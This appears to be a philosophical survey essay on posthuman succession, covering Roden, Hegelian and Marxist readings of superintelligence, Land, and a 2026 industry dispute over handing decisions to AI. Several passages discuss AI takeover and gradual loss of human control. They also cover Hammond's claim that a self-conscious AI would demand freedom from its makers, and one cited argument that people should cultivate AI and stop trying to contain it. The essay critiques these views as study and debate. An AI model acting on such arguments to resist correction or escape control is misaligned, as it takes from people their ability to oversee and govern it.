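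Under Roden's disconnection thesis, whether a being is posthuman depends on its history, specifically whether it has broken away from the wide human. Lacking some human essence, such as reason or language, does not make a being posthuman, and a posthuman need not be more intelligent than people. A superintelligence that remained under human control would still be part of the wide human, however far it surpassed people, whereas a modestly intelligent system that broke away would not. The boundary can be vague because most systems depend on people for some things but not others. Roden does not predict that a disconnection will happen.

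Because posthumans would have a separate history and perhaps very different minds, their lives might have values that humans could not grasp. In the talk *Humanism vs. Transhumanism Debate*, Roden (2012) argues that people may be unable to evaluate posthuman lives but cannot ignore them, because whoever makes posthumans shares responsibility for them. He proposes that transhumanists find out what value those lives have by making posthumans or becoming posthuman themselves.

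If Roden is right, Sutton's pride is premature and so is any blanket condemnation. Yudkowsky can reply that people have only human standards to judge by, and that a mind that repeats one moment forever fails by those standards. Roden holds that those standards may be a poor guide to a life unlike any humans have known. They disagree about how far human standards apply to such minds, and no present evidence settles the question.

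People can judge the transition even if they know little about the lives that would follow it. Killing the present population, or taking power from it without consent, would harm people whose interests we already understand. Ignorance about those later lives is also a reason to move slowly, because some ways of learning about them are irreversible. Someone who alters herself gradually, as Bostrom recommends, can stop if she dislikes the result. A population of machines that no longer depends on people would be hard to remove, so Roden's remedy carries the greatest risk where people know least.

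### What must a successor inherit?

The authors also differ on what has to survive the change for it to count as a good one.

| Author | What happens to humans | What must carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | They may become posthuman by choice, or lose out to minds that compete better | Each person's memories, many basic desires and relationships |
| Yudkowsky in the 1990s | They become or create their successors | Little beyond greater intelligence |
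| Yudkowsky and Soares | They die if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods | Human values in detail |
| Kurzweil | They merge with machines | The pattern of each person's mind |
| Moravec | Machines inherit the world, and some people may join them | Descent from human makers; for individuals, the pattern of the mind |
| Sutton | Power passes to AIs or augmented humans | Nothing fixed, since kinship is a choice |
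| Roden | Some descendants of human society may break away | Only the history of descent |

Continuity of memory matters to an individual who hopes to survive, as the case of Bloggs and Haydn shows. It matters much less to whether a species continues, since we call children successors even though they don't remember their parents' lives.

Culture survives more easily than people might expect, but an AI can know a culture without caring about it. An AI trained on human writing could quote every published poem, and so could one designed only to make paperclips, if poems helped it persuade people to sell it steel.

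Whether people would welcome a successor to humanity seems to depend mostly on its values. Many people would be glad to know that friendly aliens who shared our concerns would arrive after humanity died out, even though we had no common history with them. Patel's example keeps everything except the shared values, and few people would be glad of the result.

In the plain sense, a successor only has to take over the position, as a conqueror can succeed a king he has killed. The word "successor" becomes misleading when someone uses it as a reason to approve of the succession. Moravec's "children" and Sutton's "offspring" suggest a bond like the one between parents and children, but that bond depends on values that neither author guarantees.

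### The dispute of November 2026

Executives at the leading AI companies have recently argued over a less dramatic form of succession, in which people hand decision-making to AI because it makes better decisions. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called the expectation that this will happen a "silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him explaining that people in the industry share this expectation because they think the outcome is inevitable, without agreeing that it is good.

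Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) describes a man in San Francisco who worked at a large AI laboratory and expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer that outcome, but he was resigned to it and thought it much better than everyone dying.

The argument became public on 25 November, when Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying that once the evidence shows the cars are safer than human drivers, refusing to hand over the wheel is irrational. Mills also quoted Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, who had said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions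 over to AI.

Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes him as writing that defenders of autocracy have claimed since antiquity that it makes better decisions than democracy. Even if that were true, he wrote, it would not justify giving up self-determination, and the same argument applies "word for word against governance by AI". He distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he thinks are often desirable to automate. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Axios stood by its report.

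His distinction is a fairly good answer to the argument from self-driving cars. People agree on what makes a driver safe and can count the crashes, but they disagree about how to divide wealth or what a country owes its neighbours, so no record of success could show that an AI had decided those questions correctly.

The distinction is weaker against a gradual loss of control. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives his own views and not necessarily the company's, Ball imagines a firm whose AI does research, negotiates contracts and allocates capital better than any rival with human staff. Its owners have a strong incentive to stop interfering. If most firms do the same, people lose their primacy over the economy without anyone having voted for this. Every step in that process automates a task, and Amodei often favours that kind of handover.

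Amodei does accept some limits, writing that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for its Claude models to build their successors fully autonomously. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that he did not say where the line should be. The article also reports Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September.

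Wang, a rival executive at Meta, wrote that people "should not be okay" with a handover of society to AI. Yet *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’* (Nash) quotes him as finding it "hard to imagine" that humanity would keep control of a superintelligence. These views are consistent, but they leave open what would prevent a handover. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes Amodei accusing unnamed chief executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

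Ball defends human primacy by appealing to continuity. He argues that people built civilisation, so AI systems may join what he calls a "human conversation" but should not take it over. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* objects that this argument gives virtue and value no role. History alone does seem too weak a reason, since having built something doesn't show that one should always run it. A stronger reason is Amodei's argument against autocracy, that people are entitled to govern themselves even when someone else might do it better.

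Self-government also requires understanding. Conitzer describes a possible outcome of recursive self-improvement in which AI thinks in terms that people can't follow. Asking for our opinion would then be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it wants dinner or the park first, but it can't compare countries it has never seen. People in that position might keep every formal right to decide, and a benevolent AI might consult them faithfully, but it might still learn little from their answers about what they would want if they understood.

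## What does it mean to call superintelligence the outcome of a dialectic?

Several writers who draw on the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831) doubt that a superintelligence would be as foreign to people as a family's plans are to Conitzer's dog. They think it would grow out of human reason as a later stage of the same history. Calling it the outcome of a dialectic also means that a contradiction within the human stage leads to the next stage, which keeps something of the human one.

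### Hegel's dialectic

*Synthetic Counteradaptation* (Frisch, Kay and Moreira Tomei, 2025) takes its example of a dialectic from the opening of Hegel's *Science of Logic*, which begins with the barest thought, that of being. The thought of something that simply is, without a colour, a size or a place, is so empty that it does not differ from the thought of nothing. But nothing can also be thought about, so in that sense it is. Each thought turns into the other as soon as one tries to hold on to it. Hegel calls the passage between them becoming, in which things come into existence and go out of it.

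Becoming cancels being and nothing as separate, self-sufficient ideas, but it also keeps them as parts of a richer idea, because nobody can explain coming into existence without using both. Hegel's word for this is *Aufhebung*, usually translated as "sublation", from a German verb that can mean to cancel, to keep or to lift up. The idea of pure being breaks down when one tries to think it through, without any objection from outside. The newsletter essay *The Pope Interrupts the Talking Machine* interprets Hegel as holding that thinking needs its own errors and contradictions to get past its earlier limits.

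Textbooks often simplify Hegel's method to "thesis, antithesis, synthesis". Johann Gottlieb Fichte, Hegel's older contemporary, used these three terms, and later writers attached them to Hegel. Hegel had to show, case by case, that the first idea leads to the second, whereas the formula suggests that any two things can be set against each other to produce a third that combines them.

Frisch and colleagues apply sublation to the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in one game against the champion Lee Sedol, who won a later game with an equally unexpected move. Researchers have since used an AI tutor to teach amateurs a trick that beats very strong programs. Frisch and colleagues see a likeness to sublation in the way each strategy builds on the one before. But these strategies come from opponents trying to beat each other, and none of them contradicts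 itself.

Geist, translated as "mind" or "spirit", is Hegel's word for the shared, historical life of reasoning beings. Languages, legal systems and sciences belong to it. Individuals keep them going, but no individual could have made them alone. Geist has a history because a community's idea of itself affects what it does. People who come to see themselves as citizens rather than a king's subjects will demand laws to match, and living under those laws changes their idea of themselves again. Hegel thought this history moved towards greater freedom.

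*What Hegel Has to Teach Us About AI* (Blog of the APA, 2023) explains that, for Hegel, mind first arises in nature with life. It rejects the common caricature of Geist as a cosmic super-mind that expresses itself as the material universe. An organism has its own purpose, to maintain its form and flourish. A language model has no such stake in its answers, and engineers keep its hardware running. Anyone who wants a Hegelian account of AI must therefore show either that a machine can have something equivalent to life or that reason doesn't depend on life.

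Hegel also held that a change in quantity can become a change in quality. Water, for example, stays liquid as it cools degree by degree, then turns to ice. The principle seems to fit AI, since laboratories steadily add data and computing power in the hope of producing something new. But the principle can't be used to predict at what point the change will come or what it will produce, just as people had to learn the freezing point of water by measuring it.

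### Humanity, its machine opposite and a post-human unity

The simplest way to apply the dialectic to AI is to treat humanity as the thesis, the machine as its antithesis, and a post-human unity of the two as the expected synthesis. Zachman's student essay *Artificially Geistige* comes close to this scheme. Its thesis is the belief that human beings are the only conscious things on Earth. Its antithesis is an "artificial Geist", a community of conscious machines with the internet as its historical record. Zachman expects this community to one day replace the purpose its makers gave it with its own. In the essay, OpenAI plays the role that Socrates and Jesus played in earlier ages, overturning what everyone took for granted.

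Zachman leaves the synthesis open. People might accept machines as equals, keep them as a servant class, or end up as servants themselves. Because this account fits all three outcomes, it doesn't help predict which one will happen.

It is also unclear whether the opposition is dialectical. Zachman writes that the antithesis will come from outside the human Geist. Seeing a black swan refutes the belief that all swans are white, but that belief has not undermined itself. Zachman would have to show that belief in human uniqueness undermines itself. One could try to argue that it does, because people who prize reason as what sets them apart have a motive to study it closely, and once they can describe it exactly, they may be able to build it.

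Even a real contradiction does not have to end in sublation, which preserves what it cancels. If machines killed everyone, the outcome would preserve very little of humanity. Zachman admits that the clash might end history.

The essay assumes that AI will reach the singularity and that consciousness arises in any sufficiently complex system. Zachman calls the second assumption functionalism, but most functionalists hold the narrower view that a state counts as a pain or a belief because of the role it plays in the system. On that view, complexity alone does not produce a mind.

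Zachman's "Turing Trolley Problem" is meant to show that people will have to treat such machines as persons. A runaway trolley will kill either three humans or three synthetic people, and from a distance you can't tell which group is on which track. You would have to treat the two tracks alike, but only because you don't know which is which. The same would be true if the synthetic people were mannequins.

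### Negarestani: mind as something a community does

Reza Negarestani, an Iranian philosopher and former systems engineer, worked out a far more developed account in *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018). He draws on Hegel but leaves out the theology and the idea that history has a fixed goal. Negarestani defines mind by what it does, which is to organise the world so that one can reason about it.

This takes more than recognising patterns. At the book's launch, Negarestani and his editor, Mackay, discussed the example of the judgement "this is blue". Anyone who makes it is committed to other judgements, such as that the thing has a colour and that it isn't red. A sensor that lights up in front of blue objects has no such commitments. The network that connects judgements in this way is a language, and a language belongs to a community.

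*Hegel and AGI* (Frisch, 2022) is a bachelor's thesis that compares Negarestani with the philosopher Yuk Hui. Frisch explains the social part of Negarestani's account with the example of a broken bicycle. The damage looks like a senseless accident to the man who has the bicycle, until he learns that someone broke it because he had stolen it from them. To make sense of the damage, the two had to exchange reasons, and in doing so each treated the other as someone who has reasons. For Negarestani, mind exists in such exchanges, so no single brain contains it.

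Negarestani works out what an artificial mind would need by starting with a simple automaton that has sensors and adding abilities to it. The automaton must be able to orient itself in space and time and communicate with others of its kind. None of these abilities requires a biological body, which is how he avoids the objection that mind needs life.

It follows that humans are already a general intelligence, one form among possible others. For Negarestani, "human" means the capacity to reflect on one's own thinking and revise it. He told Mackay that the human and AGI are both defined by the task of finding new forms of experience that let one understand more of reality. People have long done this by artificial means, such as writing and mathematics. A machine that did it would continue the same work in a different material.

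On this view, the fear that AGI will surpass and replace humanity depends on two fixed pictures, one of humans as rational animals whose nature will not change and one of AGI as a cold, alien reasoner. Negarestani thinks neither picture is tenable on reflection, and Frisch sums up his position by calling the technological singularity "a confusion of reason". Negarestani compares future intelligence to children, who remember their parents but do not let them decide what they can become.

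Frisch's conclusion that AGI cannot exceed people's cognitive abilities does not follow from the premise that it would share their cognitive aim. Two chess players can share an aim even if one of them wins every game. Kinship with a superintelligence would not guarantee our safety either, as Patel's example of the Nazis showed. A person who fears being killed by a superintelligence is not confused merely because it would be a reasoner like us.

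The argument works better against a narrower fear, which Frisch finds in Land, that AGI will end people's ability to understand the world. A machine that is intelligent in Negarestani's sense can give reasons and respond to them, so in principle it can explain itself, though an explanation might take more time than anyone has. A system might also outperform people at nearly every task without exchanging reasons with them. Negarestani could decline to call such a system intelligent, but it could still run the economy. *Reza Negarestani's Intelligence & Spirit*, an outline by a reader partway through the book, notes that the book has little about deep learning and does not address the arguments about alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend.

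In an earlier essay in the journal e-flux, Negarestani wrote that reason has a programme of revision "over which human has no hold". If reason may revise everything that people now value, a successor might inherit only the habit of revising, which makes the continuity he offers between people and their successors look weaker. On the practical side, he thinks education, from early nurture onwards, is the most concrete thing he can contribute to the future of intelligence.

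### The singularity as a "dialectical necessity"

Most Hegelians who write about AI doubt that machines can reason at all. Richard Dien Winfield, for example, holds that mind requires a living body that organises itself. Ermylos Plevrakis is less doubtful, and finds nothing in Hegel's account of mind that rules out artificial subjects. Sheikholeslam and Rezaee (2026), in *Logic after Human*, an article in Persian with an English summary, go much further. They use "singularity" for the point at which AI passes human cognitive ability and starts to improve itself recursively, and they call it a "dialectical necessity". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

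1. Life is a process of self-reference, so an artefact could have it.
2. No fixed border separates the understanding, which works with fixed concepts, from reason, which grasps how concepts turn into one another.
3. As data and computing power accumulate, a change in quantity will become a change in quality, and artificial reason will appear.
4. Machines are already taking over from people the role of the subject, the one who acts and directs.
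5. Matter itself contains what Hegel called negativity, the power of a thing to undo its own fixed form, and quantum computers will make use of it.

The claim about life relies on the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who defined a living system as a network of processes that produces its own components, which in turn keep the network going. A cell fits the definition because its enzymes help build the membrane that holds them together. Sheikholeslam and Rezaee think the definition closely matches Hegel's idea of life, and that feedback loops could allow technology to produce itself in the same way. But a thermostat has a feedback loop and doesn't make its own parts, and an AI agent that rewrites its code still depends on people for chips and electricity. Roden's self-sustaining robots would come much closer to meeting the definition. It therefore allows for artificial life,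 but present AI does not meet it.

Hegel did object to sharply separating understanding from reason, and described the fixed concept as an essential moment of reason. Sheikholeslam and Rezaee accept that today's AI works only at the level of the understanding. If Hegel was right, reason requires the understanding, but something that has understanding won't necessarily reach reason.

To support the leap from quantity to quality, they cite the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in 1972 that large systems have properties one cannot predict from the laws that govern their parts. But if nobody can predict the new properties, nobody can predict that reason will be among them. They also mention that even the builders of deep-learning systems cannot follow the systems' inner workings, but that may show only that the systems are very large. Negarestani told Mackay that the "mere accumulation of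 formal learning algorithms" cannot yield standards for judging and revising one's beliefs. He emphasizes how the processes fit together.

Sheikholeslam and Rezaee partly agree, since they say the leap requires a structure that organises and reflects on itself. The argument about quantity then depends on the one about life. The mathematical proofs of 2026 support a more modest version of the argument about quantity, because much smaller models could not produce such proofs, though training methods improved along with scale.

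The idea that machines are becoming subjects starts from Hegel's remark that the plough is more honourable than the enjoyments it makes possible, because it outlasts them. Marx later described factory machinery as the real virtuoso of the workshop, with the worker reduced to watching over it. He had criticised Hegel for turning thought into a mysterious independent subject, but Sheikholeslam and Rezaee argue that Marx unintentionally moved the mystery into the machine, and so prepared the ground for a post-human subject. But a machine can direct people's movements without having any goals, as an escalator does when it sets the pace of everyone standing on it.

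The appeal to quantum physics is the weakest part of Sheikholeslam and Rezaee's argument. They take from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger the idea that modern technology reduces everything to stock waiting for use, so that objects no longer seem to resist people. They argue that quantum particles then reveal a deeper resistance, because they have no settled properties until someone measures them. They identify this with Hegel's negativity and treat quantum computing as a prerequisite for artificial superintelligence, but the only source they give for that requirement is a post on a personal website.

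There is good reason to reject this view. An ordinary computer can calculate anything that a quantum computer can, though sometimes far more slowly, and the systems that proved theorems in 2026 ran on ordinary chips. The comparison with Hegel is also loose, because a particle without a definite position is not a contradiction, and physicists describe its state exactly with an equation. All matter obeys quantum physics, so if that gave matter an inner tendency towards mind, even a brick would have this tendency.

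If we grant everything except the quantum physics, the argument shows that a Hegelian has no reason to rule out the singularity. The article's subtitle uses the word "possibility". Showing that the singularity is necessary would be much harder, since any of Chalmers's defeaters, such as a war or a ban, might stop the process. Hegel is also a poor authority for a forecast, because he thought philosophers understand an age only when it is nearly over. He compared philosophy to the owl of Minerva, which flies only at dusk.

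In the title phrase "post-human logic," Sheikholeslam and Rezaee use "logic" as Hegel did, to mean the way thought and reality develop, not a new set of rules for valid inference. In their view, people have purposes and self-awareness but limited powers, while technology has great power but no self-awareness. They expect a unity of tool, purpose and consciousness to resolve this tension, in a form of reason that continues human reason beyond its biological limits. They conclude that people should cultivate AI and stop trying to contain it.

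That advice is hard to reconcile with the claim that the singularity must come, because containment would then fail whatever anyone recommends. A Hegelian can answer that historical necessity works through people's choices, as a revolution needs revolutionaries. But then some people may choose containment, and the argument doesn't show that they must fail.

### Would a self-conscious machine want freedom?

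In *Hegel and the AI Mind* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025), the economist Samuel Hammond asks what a machine would want if it became self-conscious. He suggests that higher intelligences may always pursue freedom for its own sake, because a mind that reflects on itself comes to demand the right to govern itself. He calls this danger the "metaphysical AI alignment problem".

Engineers could in principle remove a paperclip machine's reason to resist being switched off by giving it a better goal. But Hammond hypothesizes that a machine's wish for freedom would survive even if its makers had specified its values perfectly. He cites Immanuel Kant, who held that a rational will must give itself the moral law, so others cannot instill it through training.

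Hammond mentions Hegel's interpretation of the French Revolution as a product of "abstract freedom", and calls the Terror a "world-historic alignment failure". For Hegel, abstract freedom is the bare power to reject every limit, and it is destructive because people who hold to it can't settle on any institution to live under. Fuller freedom comes from living with others under laws that one can recognise as one's own. A machine that reached this fuller freedom might therefore be a good citizen, while one that stopped at abstract freedom would be dangerous. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't explain how to get a machine past the dangerous stage.

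Hammond's "invariably" is too strong if humans are any guide. People are self-conscious, yet many give up some independence for safety or comfort. The Anthropic employees Axios described would in many cases hand authority to AI.

Self-reference alone also seems unlikely to lead to any demand for freedom. In *The Thinking Machine*, the philosopher Alex Taek-Gwang Lee (2026) recalls Kant's example of a turnspit, a device that rotates meat over a fire. Once wound up, it moves by itself, but it only carries out what its maker built into it. Kant thought that even self-consciousness would not make a being free if outside causes ultimately fixed its inner states. Lee concludes that a system that checks and corrects itself against a standard has still not set that standard itself.

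Rousse proposes a stricter test in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*. On this account, reflective self-consciousness requires a unified standpoint from which a subject can take a view of how things are, judge that view by norms of truth and value, and revise it for reasons. A model that rereads its answer and fixes an arithmetic mistake does something that looks similar. To test Hammond's claim, one would need to find out whether a system that also questioned the norms it used would ask for independence. Even then, Kant's objection would remain, because the request could come from the system's training.

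### Hui's contrary reading

Yuk Hui, a philosopher from Hong Kong, sees the likeness between Hegel's philosophy and modern machines as a warning. His *Recursivity and Contingency* (2019) connects Hegel's logic with cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. In an interview with Lovink, *Cybernetics for the Twenty-First Century* (2019), Hui described recursion as a spiral in which each loop differs from the last. A clockwork machine breaks down when something unforeseen happens, but a recursive system absorbs the event and develops through it, as an organism does and as machine learning now does.

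Hegel's logic works in the same way, on Hui's reading. Thought encounters what is foreign to it, finds a rational structure there, and returns to itself enriched. According to Frisch, Hui's complaint is that this process leaves nothing outside. Nature starts as something independent and ends as a stage that reason had to pass through. Cybernetics then built this logic into machines. Such a technological system would develop its own way of knowing, which people could not follow, and impose it on the whole world. Hui told Lovink that philosophy must resist the "totalizing tendency in organic thinking", which he sees in projects ranging from social credit systems to superintelligence.

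Hui, Sheikholeslam and Rezaee all see Hegel's logic in feedback systems that observe themselves, known as second-order cybernetics. Sheikholeslam and Rezaee welcome the outcome as a new stage of spirit, while Hui wants to prevent it. Hegel's logic alone therefore isn't enough to determine whether the outcome would be good.

Hui looks for an alternative in Friedrich Schelling. Erkan (2020) explains in *Yuk Hui’s Axio-Cosmology of the Unknown*, a review of the book, that for Schelling people sense nature before they make it an object of thought. Schelling also sees each organism as a whole that others always influence, so the system stays open. Cultures have understood technology in different ways, and Hui's political proposal, "technodiversity", is that they develop different technologies instead of joining a single system.

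Frisch replies that Hui's Hegel is one-sided. Karen Ng, a Hegel scholar, reads the logic as starting from life, so that nature can change the logic and the logic can change nature. The French philosopher Jean-Luc Nancy finds in Hegel a restless movement that undoes every finished system, and Slavoj Žižek writes that truth in Hegel is never whole or consistent. Negarestani, too, values Hegel as a sceptic who questions categories that Kant took as given. These readings make it hard to say that Hegel's philosophy must be closed, but they don't answer Hui's claim about technology, because a technological system that absorbs everything around it would be just as dangerous whatever Hegel meant.

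According to Frisch, Hui calls such a system closed in the sense that it exchanges no information with its surroundings and only incorporates them. Yet a service that recommends films takes in information with every click. It could still be called closed in that the clicks don't change its objective, which might be to keep people watching. Lee makes a similar point about language models. Training adjusts a model's parameters, but people choose the architecture and objective beforehand, and a model in use typically doesn't change its parameters at all.

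Lee's essay replies to a later book, *Kant Machine* (2026), in which Hui calls recursion the "soul" of generative AI. Lee objects that the word covers very different operations. It can refer to a function defined in terms of itself, a thermostat's feedback, the gradual reduction of errors in training, or the prediction of each next word from the words so far. These all return to an earlier state, but in different ways and for different purposes. The objection also applies to Hui's 2019 book and to Sheikholeslam and Rezaee, since they all infer a shared nature from a shared pattern. It would be somewhat weaker for a system that could rewrite its own objective and test, because Lee looks for freedom in the power to change the conditions of one's own development.

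Hui's worry about uniformity doesn't depend on whether machines are free. In 2019 he asked whether Huawei, under American pressure, would develop its own operating system or "another version of Android coded in Chinese". Similarly, if laboratories in different countries train similar models on similar text and judge them by similar tests, they may all produce the same kind of superintelligence.

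## What do Marxist and accelerationist writers make of the same outcome?

More than a century before Hui, Karl Marx described a technological system that takes over people's knowledge and then rules them. He identified the system with capital, the money that owners invest in wages and machines to make more money, and he expected it to undermine itself. Later writers have extended his argument to machines as capable as people. Some think such machines would free people from capitalism, and others think they would let capitalism continue without people.

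### Marx's "moving contradiction"

Marx makes the argument in an 1858 notebook, in a passage known as the "Fragment on Machines". He starts from the difference between a tool and a machine. A craftsman guides a tool with his own skill, but in an automated factory the machine has the skill, and the worker feeds it and guards against interruptions.

Marx traced the machine's skill partly to science but mostly to the division of labour, in which owners split a craft into ever simpler operations until a mechanism could perform them. Pasquinelli (2026), in *Vectors for Workers*, places AI in the same history, as part of an automation of knowledge that began at least as early as the industrial revolution. Language models fit this account fairly well, since they learn from text that people wrote for other purposes.

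Marx called machines "organs of the human brain, created by the human hand", and used the English phrase "general intellect" for the social knowledge built into them. *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* finds the phrase in British debates about mass education in the 1820s. It refers to what a whole society knows, not to a single superhuman mind. *Marx against Marx* adds that Marx used the concept nowhere else, and that the passage is mainly about machinery as a form of capital.

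In Marx's theory, the value of a product depends on the labour time society needs to make it. Employers profit from surplus labour, the hours people work beyond those that cover their own living costs. A machine can increase value only by passing on the value of the labour that went into building it, or by making the things workers live on cheaper to produce, so that more of the working day is surplus.

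Suppose 100 people work eight hours a day, and four of those hours cover their living costs. Their employers gain 400 hours of surplus labour a day. Machinery that halves the cost of living raises this to 600. But if the machinery also lets ten people do all the work, they can provide at most 80 hours, however cheap their living becomes. If nobody works, there is no surplus labour, even if the factories produce more goods than ever. Each employer still gains by automating before the others, because he can sell at the going price while paying less in wages.

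Marx called capital "the moving contradiction" because it "presses to reduce labour time to a minimum" yet treats labour time as the only measure and source of wealth. He concluded that production based on exchange value would break down. The machines would remain useful after they stopped being capital, and everyone could use the time the machines saved to develop their own abilities. The argument has the form of a Hegelian sublation, since the pressure comes from inside the system and the next stage keeps the machines and the knowledge.

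In *The ‘Fragment on Machines’*, Heinrich thinks the passage rests on a one-sided theory of crisis that Marx held in the 1850s, and that the first volume of *Capital* implicitly corrects it. In *Capital*, saving labour is an ordinary way for employers to increase their surplus, so it is not in itself a sign of collapse. This is a good answer as long as displaced workers find jobs elsewhere and total hours don't fall, but it is weaker if machines can take the new jobs as well.

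Marx, however, expected direct labour to remain "indispensable but subordinate", with people acting as watchmen over production. An AGI could take over the watching too. In late 2026, OpenAI's research agents succeeded most often at monitoring training runs, which is a watchman's job.

### If machines could do all the work

In a 2021 special issue on transhumanism in the Marxist journal New Proposals, Sam Popowich finds two possibilities in Marx's passage, the hopeful one that people free themselves from capital and the fearful one that capital frees itself from people.

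Left accelerationists, such as Nick Srnicek, Alex Williams and Aaron Bastani, expect the first. They want to speed up automation and use it to end the need for wage labour. Bastani calls the result "fully automated luxury communism". James Steinhoff and Atle Mikkola Kjøsen, who edited the special issue, object that this doesn't explain how capital would end. They note that Kurzweil expects business models to survive the singularity, so acceleration alone might lead to superintelligent businesses.

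The orthodox Marxist view is that an economy without workers could not be capitalist. Cosmonaut's *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (2021) defends Marx's claim that labour creates value "and nothing else does", and applies it to AI as well. Kjøsen, a media scholar at the University of Western Ontario, examined this claim in a 2013 paper, *Do Androids Dream of Surplus Value?* Marx called machines "dead labour", meaning past work stored in an object, and according to Socialist Studies' *The Night Shift*, Kjøsen counted even sophisticated robots as that. *Inhuman Power* (2019), which he wrote with Steinhoff and Nick Dyer-Witheford, asks what happens when the machine has general intelligence. The argument runs roughly as follows:

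1. Capitalism needs workers who can produce more than it costs to keep them.
2. Marx assumed that only humans could fill this role, because he credited only humans with the creativity and purpose that labour requires.
3. An AGI could do whatever a human worker can. Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, notes that the book uses research on animals and AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol to question whether creativity is peculiar to humans.
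4. Machines could therefore take the workers' place while capital went on growing, and humanity would become "outdated hardware".

Kjøsen has to revise Marx's claim that only human labour creates value. He can keep the rest of the theory if anything that fills the worker's role in the economy can create value, whatever it is made of.

The revision is easier to defend if value comes from a social relation rather than a special human power. Cosmonaut's *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) supports that premise, although it aims to defend Marx. It points out that Marx never used human creativity to explain value and mocked the idea that labour has a "supernatural creative power".

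But general intelligence alone would not make a machine a worker in Marx's sense. If a company owns an AGI outright, as it owns a lathe, competition should push the price of its services down towards the cost of building and running it, leaving no lasting surplus. An AGI would be more like a worker if it had to sell its services to pay for its own chips and electricity. Capitalism without humans would therefore need machines that sell their labour and buy things for themselves, as well as machines that can do every job.

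If the orthodox view is right, a fully automated economy would produce goods but not value, and "capitalism" would be the wrong name for it. The people it left out would still be no better off. Noonan, a critic of the book, describes its scenario as one in which a tiny ruling class uses intelligent machines to satisfy its every whim and treats everyone else as surplus. That could happen whether or not the machines create value.

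The publisher's description on AbeBooks gives one other outcome short of communist revolution, in which people become "transhumans working for a wage until the heat death of the universe". In an interview with Justie, in *The Rise of AI-Capitalism*, Dyer-Witheford described a slower process. Early capitalism drove people off the land and into factories, and "futuristic accumulation" would do the reverse, pushing them to the edge of the economy over centuries and then discarding them. He thought powerlessness would be a bigger problem than joblessness, because workers have little bargaining power when employers barely need them.

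Dyer-Witheford therefore rejects acceleration and recommends refusal through strikes, protests and campaigns against surveillance. He accepts that AI could have liberating uses, but says that the companies building it design their commercial priorities into it. This qualifies Marx's remark that machinery stays useful after it stops being capital. A spinning machine can make cloth for anyone, but a system trained to keep people looking at advertisements would need more than a new owner to serve other purposes.

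### Land: capital becomes the intelligence

Land also expects capital to free itself from people, but he does not think a contradiction will bring this about. He draws on the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, whose *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) describes capitalism as a process that keeps breaking up traditional customs and loyalties. They thought it also ties people down again, for example through the state and the family. Land adopted the first idea and treated these restraints as obstacles.

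Land shares the outcome with some Hegelian and Marxist writers but not their method, since he, like Deleuze, rejects Hegel's dialectic. In Marx's account, capital undermines itself as it grows and people inherit what it has built, whereas Land thinks growth makes capital stronger and nothing human has to survive.

Land's account begins with a loop in which a firm that finds a better technique earns more money, which pays for the search for still better techniques. Techniques that work make money whether or not anyone approves of them, so nobody has to plan where the process is going. Intelligence makes the search more effective, and firms buy it from machines once that is cheaper than buying it from people. In the end, machines do the inventing, investing and trading, and the loop no longer needs people. Land's 2014 essay *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*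 states this conclusion in its title.

Nick Land already had the idea in the early 1990s. Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a repost of a New Yorker essay, quotes his 1994 talk "Meltdown", where he said that "nothing human makes it out of the near future". A year earlier he had called capitalism "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that assembles itself from human resources. This is science fiction if taken literally, but as a metaphor it makes the reasonable point that a process of selection can look purposeful even though nobody intended its result.

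The essay also describes a hedge fund where AI made the trades and the chief data officer was working hard to replace himself with a machine, which delighted Land. This one case shows that people will sometimes help automate their own jobs, but the fund still had a human founder who invested for human purposes.

A self-reinforcing loop can still slow down if ideas become hard enough to find. Land's argument also leaves out the conditions that make markets work, such as courts that enforce contracts and states that protect property. He would like authoritarian city-states to replace democracies, which is hard to reconcile with the view that capital is unstoppable, because if it were, the form of government would hardly matter.

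At a gathering in San Francisco, the musician Grimes asked Land whether AI could serve human ends or would simply "eat the universe". He predicted that AI would persuade her that a universe eaten by technology was more beautiful. He may be right that it would persuade her, but her agreement would not be evidence that such a universe is more beautiful.

### The quarrel with Negarestani

Negarestani wrote his first book, *Cyclonopedia* (2008), under Land's influence and later turned against him. Negarestani's *Intelligence and Spirit* never mentions Land, but in *Spirit in the Crypt*, Le (2019) finds ten objections to Land in the book. Le sides with Land and answers the objections using *Crypto-Current*, a book on Bitcoin that Land was publishing in draft on his blog.

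One objection is that Land, like conservatives, treats human nature as fixed, so the only way past its limits is to get rid of people. Negarestani thinks people can get past many of those limits by revising their concepts and rules. Le replies that Land can accept this and still expect other kinds of intelligence to do better. The reply works because a species can keep improving and still be overtaken.

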